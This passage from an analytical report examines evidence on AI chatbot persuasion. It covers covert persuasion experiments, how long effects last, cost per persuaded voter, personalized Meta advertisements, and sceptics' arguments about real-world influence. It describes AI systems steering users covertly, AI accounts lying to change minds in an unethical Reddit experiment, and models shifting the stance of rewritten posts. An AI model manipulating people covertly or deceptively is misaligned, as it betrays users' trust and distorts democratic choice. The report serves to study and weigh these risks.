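If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and the standard error of a simple comparison between two of them would be √(2 / 1,050) = 0.044. The 95% interval for the covert effect would run from about −0.05 to 0.12, and would be narrower if the analysis adjusted for people's starting attitudes. The true effect could be zero, and even the top of this range is a third of the effect of one open conversation.

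The effect may be small because covert arguments are weak or because the chatbot seldom had a chance to make them. If the policy came up with only one user in ten, and covert arguments worked as well as open ones, the average effect would be 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. An assistant that steered conversations towards the policy might have a larger effect, although users would be more likely to notice.

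The experiment measured the chatbot's total influence, not the effect of personalization. The groups differed in whether and how the chatbot argued, not in how much it knew about its users. If personalization made the covert chatbot 5% more persuasive, the same gain as in the study of 707 issues, its effect would grow by less than 0.002 standard deviations. A long history with a user might help more by letting the AI see when it could raise the subject naturally, but a nine-minute conversation on an assigned topic can't test this.

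Kalla concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. This is a good reason not to apply a 21-point effect to everyone who uses an assistant. The experiment also shows that researchers can study covert persuasion for weeks, so research rules don't require experiments to be as short as most are.

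### How quickly the effect fades

Most experiments measure attitudes minutes after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the study comparing AI with expert human persuaders 5 to 10 months later, and 2,782 of them rated their attitudes again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

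Effects on behaviour faded too. In the same study, the AI had raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus. About four and a half months later, it had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Results vary over shorter periods. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, 57% of the chatbot's effect on immigration attitudes remained after five weeks. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand, a senior author of two large studies, said about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States.

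We don't know whether the personalization effect fades at the same rate. If it does, a gain of 0.43 points shrinks to 0.43 × 1.9 / 12.9 = 0.06 points after several months, and an experiment would need about 1.6 million people per group to detect it. An argument that connects with someone's own life might have a longer-lasting effect than a generic one, but the follow-up did not compare the two.

It matters less that persuasion fades if a campaign can reach people in the last week before a vote, or if people consult an assistant every day and keep giving it opportunities to argue.

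### The price of attention

Chen and colleagues arrived at the cost estimates given earlier partly by advertising a chatbot on Meta's platforms. They divided the cost of reaching one person by the assumed effect on that person a month later.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |
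| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot's apparent cost advantage depends on assuming that it would be as persuasive in real life as in the survey, while a conventional advertisement would lose almost all of its effect. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would carry over to real life. The median answer was 14%, but the calculation uses the lowest answer, 1%. With the median answer, a conventional advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots.

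Personalization barely changes these costs. If personalization made the chatbot advertised without payment 5% more persuasive, the cost would fall from $74 to about $70. Getting twice as many people to start a conversation for the same money would cut the cost from $74 to about $37.

Few people start a conversation. The researchers offered $1, and 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. A Democratic consulting firm told CBS News that it had sent more than 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 for every 100 texts.

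These campaign chatbots may also be less persuasive than the ones in experiments. One vendor's chatbot discusses only material the campaign has supplied, which prevents embarrassing mistakes but limits the facts it can use. The consulting firm trained its AI in deep canvassing, which did worse in the study of 707 issues than a basic instruction to persuade.

An AI provider's costs are very different because its users have already opened the app. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about $0.05 per conversation. If the lasting effect were 5 percentage points, a provider would pay about $1 per persuaded voter. But users would have to sit through a political argument they had not asked for.

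### Personalized advertisements on Meta

*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) tested personalized messages on people who were not being paid to read them. Language models wrote advertisements for a travel article, and the researchers ran them on Meta's platforms in the UK. Some advertisements were generic. Others adapted their tone to the audience, added themes that might interest it, or emphasized details from the article that suited it. The table shows the percentage of people reached by each advertisement who liked, shared, saved or otherwise interacted with it.

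| Audience | No text | Generic text | Adapted tone | Added themes | Selected details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18–24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Aged 55 and over | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

Personalization did not consistently increase engagement. Women responded more to the personalized texts than to the generic one, but they responded about as often to a picture with no text as to the personalized texts. Adapting the tone significantly reduced engagement among older adults. Each advertisement reached only about 500 to 800 people, so chance could easily produce a difference of four points. Meta's system also chose who saw each version within its assigned audience, so this was not a true randomized experiment.

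The wording had a clearer effect on who saw the advertisements. In a further test, the researchers set no target audience and let Meta's system choose who saw them. A picture without text went to an audience that was 62.7% male, and adding text with a tone adapted to women lowered that share to 54.4%. Text that emphasized details for young adults raised their share of the audience from 40.9% to 49.1%.

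Both shifts are about 8 percentage points, but the relative changes are larger. The share of women rose from about 37% to 46%, so the advertisement reached 22% more women for the same total audience. An experiment that assigns messages to participants can't detect this kind of gain, because the researchers decide who reads each message.

The comparison with a picture alone doesn't fully isolate personalization, since adding any text might have changed the audience. But the audience for the text with a tone adapted to men was 64.2% male, almost 10 points more than the audience for the text adapted to women, so the wording itself evidently mattered.

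Personalization could also reduce reach. Adapting the tone to people aged 55 and over cut their share of the audience from 14.1% to 8.1%. El Fraihi and colleagues suggest that Meta's system did not associate the article with older people, and that the extra cues made it seem less relevant to everyone else.

An advertiser can often ask the platform to show an advertisement to women. The gain in reach is therefore most useful where the law forbids targeting or where, as on Meta, the system may treat such a request only as a suggestion. It is also unclear how far the results apply to politics. An ethics board approved the study, and ethics limited the experiment because the researchers chose neutral topics to avoid showing people objectionable content.

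### The case against large effects in real use

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and Simon considers changing a view they already hold even harder. Simon expects both to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects that should already be visible if AI were as persuasive in real life as in experiments. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the US midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of those targeted replied. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that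 used its models, none of which gained traction with real audiences.

Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly, and treat the AI as a trusted source by default.

This is strong evidence against the idea that anyone with a good language model can now swing an election. It is much weaker evidence about personalization. Many of the midterm advertisements used AI to alter photographs or show absurd scenes, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. They were not conversations and did not draw on anyone's private history. Polls also can't reveal small effects. If AI had moved voters one point towards the Republicans, a four-point error in the other direction would have hidden it.

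Covert influence is harder still to rule out. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts to sway the midterms may have gone unnoticed, and that people who were targeted have a reason to keep quiet. We also know only about the operations that somebody caught, and clumsy ones are probably easier to catch.

How much we can learn from the absence of visible influence depends on how likely we would be to see it. Suppose we start out thinking that there is a 50% chance that a successful operation exists. If such an operation would become public 70% of the time, hearing nothing should reduce our estimate to

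0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) = 23%.

If covert influence would become public only 20% of the time, hearing nothing about it lowers the estimate only to 44%. The sceptics' evidence is therefore much stronger for open campaigns than for secret ones. That isn't evidence for covert influence, though, and Kalla's experiment gives some reason to expect its effects to be small.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that ethical and practical limits keep experiments from showing everything AI can do. In an OpenAI test, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones, whereas the AI accounts in the covert Reddit experiment reached the 98th percentile of real users. Linch considers the Reddit experiment more realistic because it was unethical, since a malicious persuader would also lie. The gap does not measure the effect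 of removing ethical limits, however, because the OpenAI test used contractors' ratings, while the Reddit experiment counted changed minds and its system picked the best of 16 drafts. Linch still gives the weak effects seen in the real world more weight than the experiments.

People can be influenced without paying attention to an argument. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation* describes an Oxford-led study in which language models rewrote social media posts on contested topics. The models consistently shifted the posts' positions, even when told to preserve the meaning. In simulations based on real networks, these small shifts gradually moved opinion across whole communities. No real population has shown this effect, and the rewriting was not personalized. But a search for persuasive chatbots or a late swing in the polls would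 probably miss this kind of influence.

When users raise a political subject themselves, for example by asking an assistant how to vote on a local tax, they are already paying attention to it.
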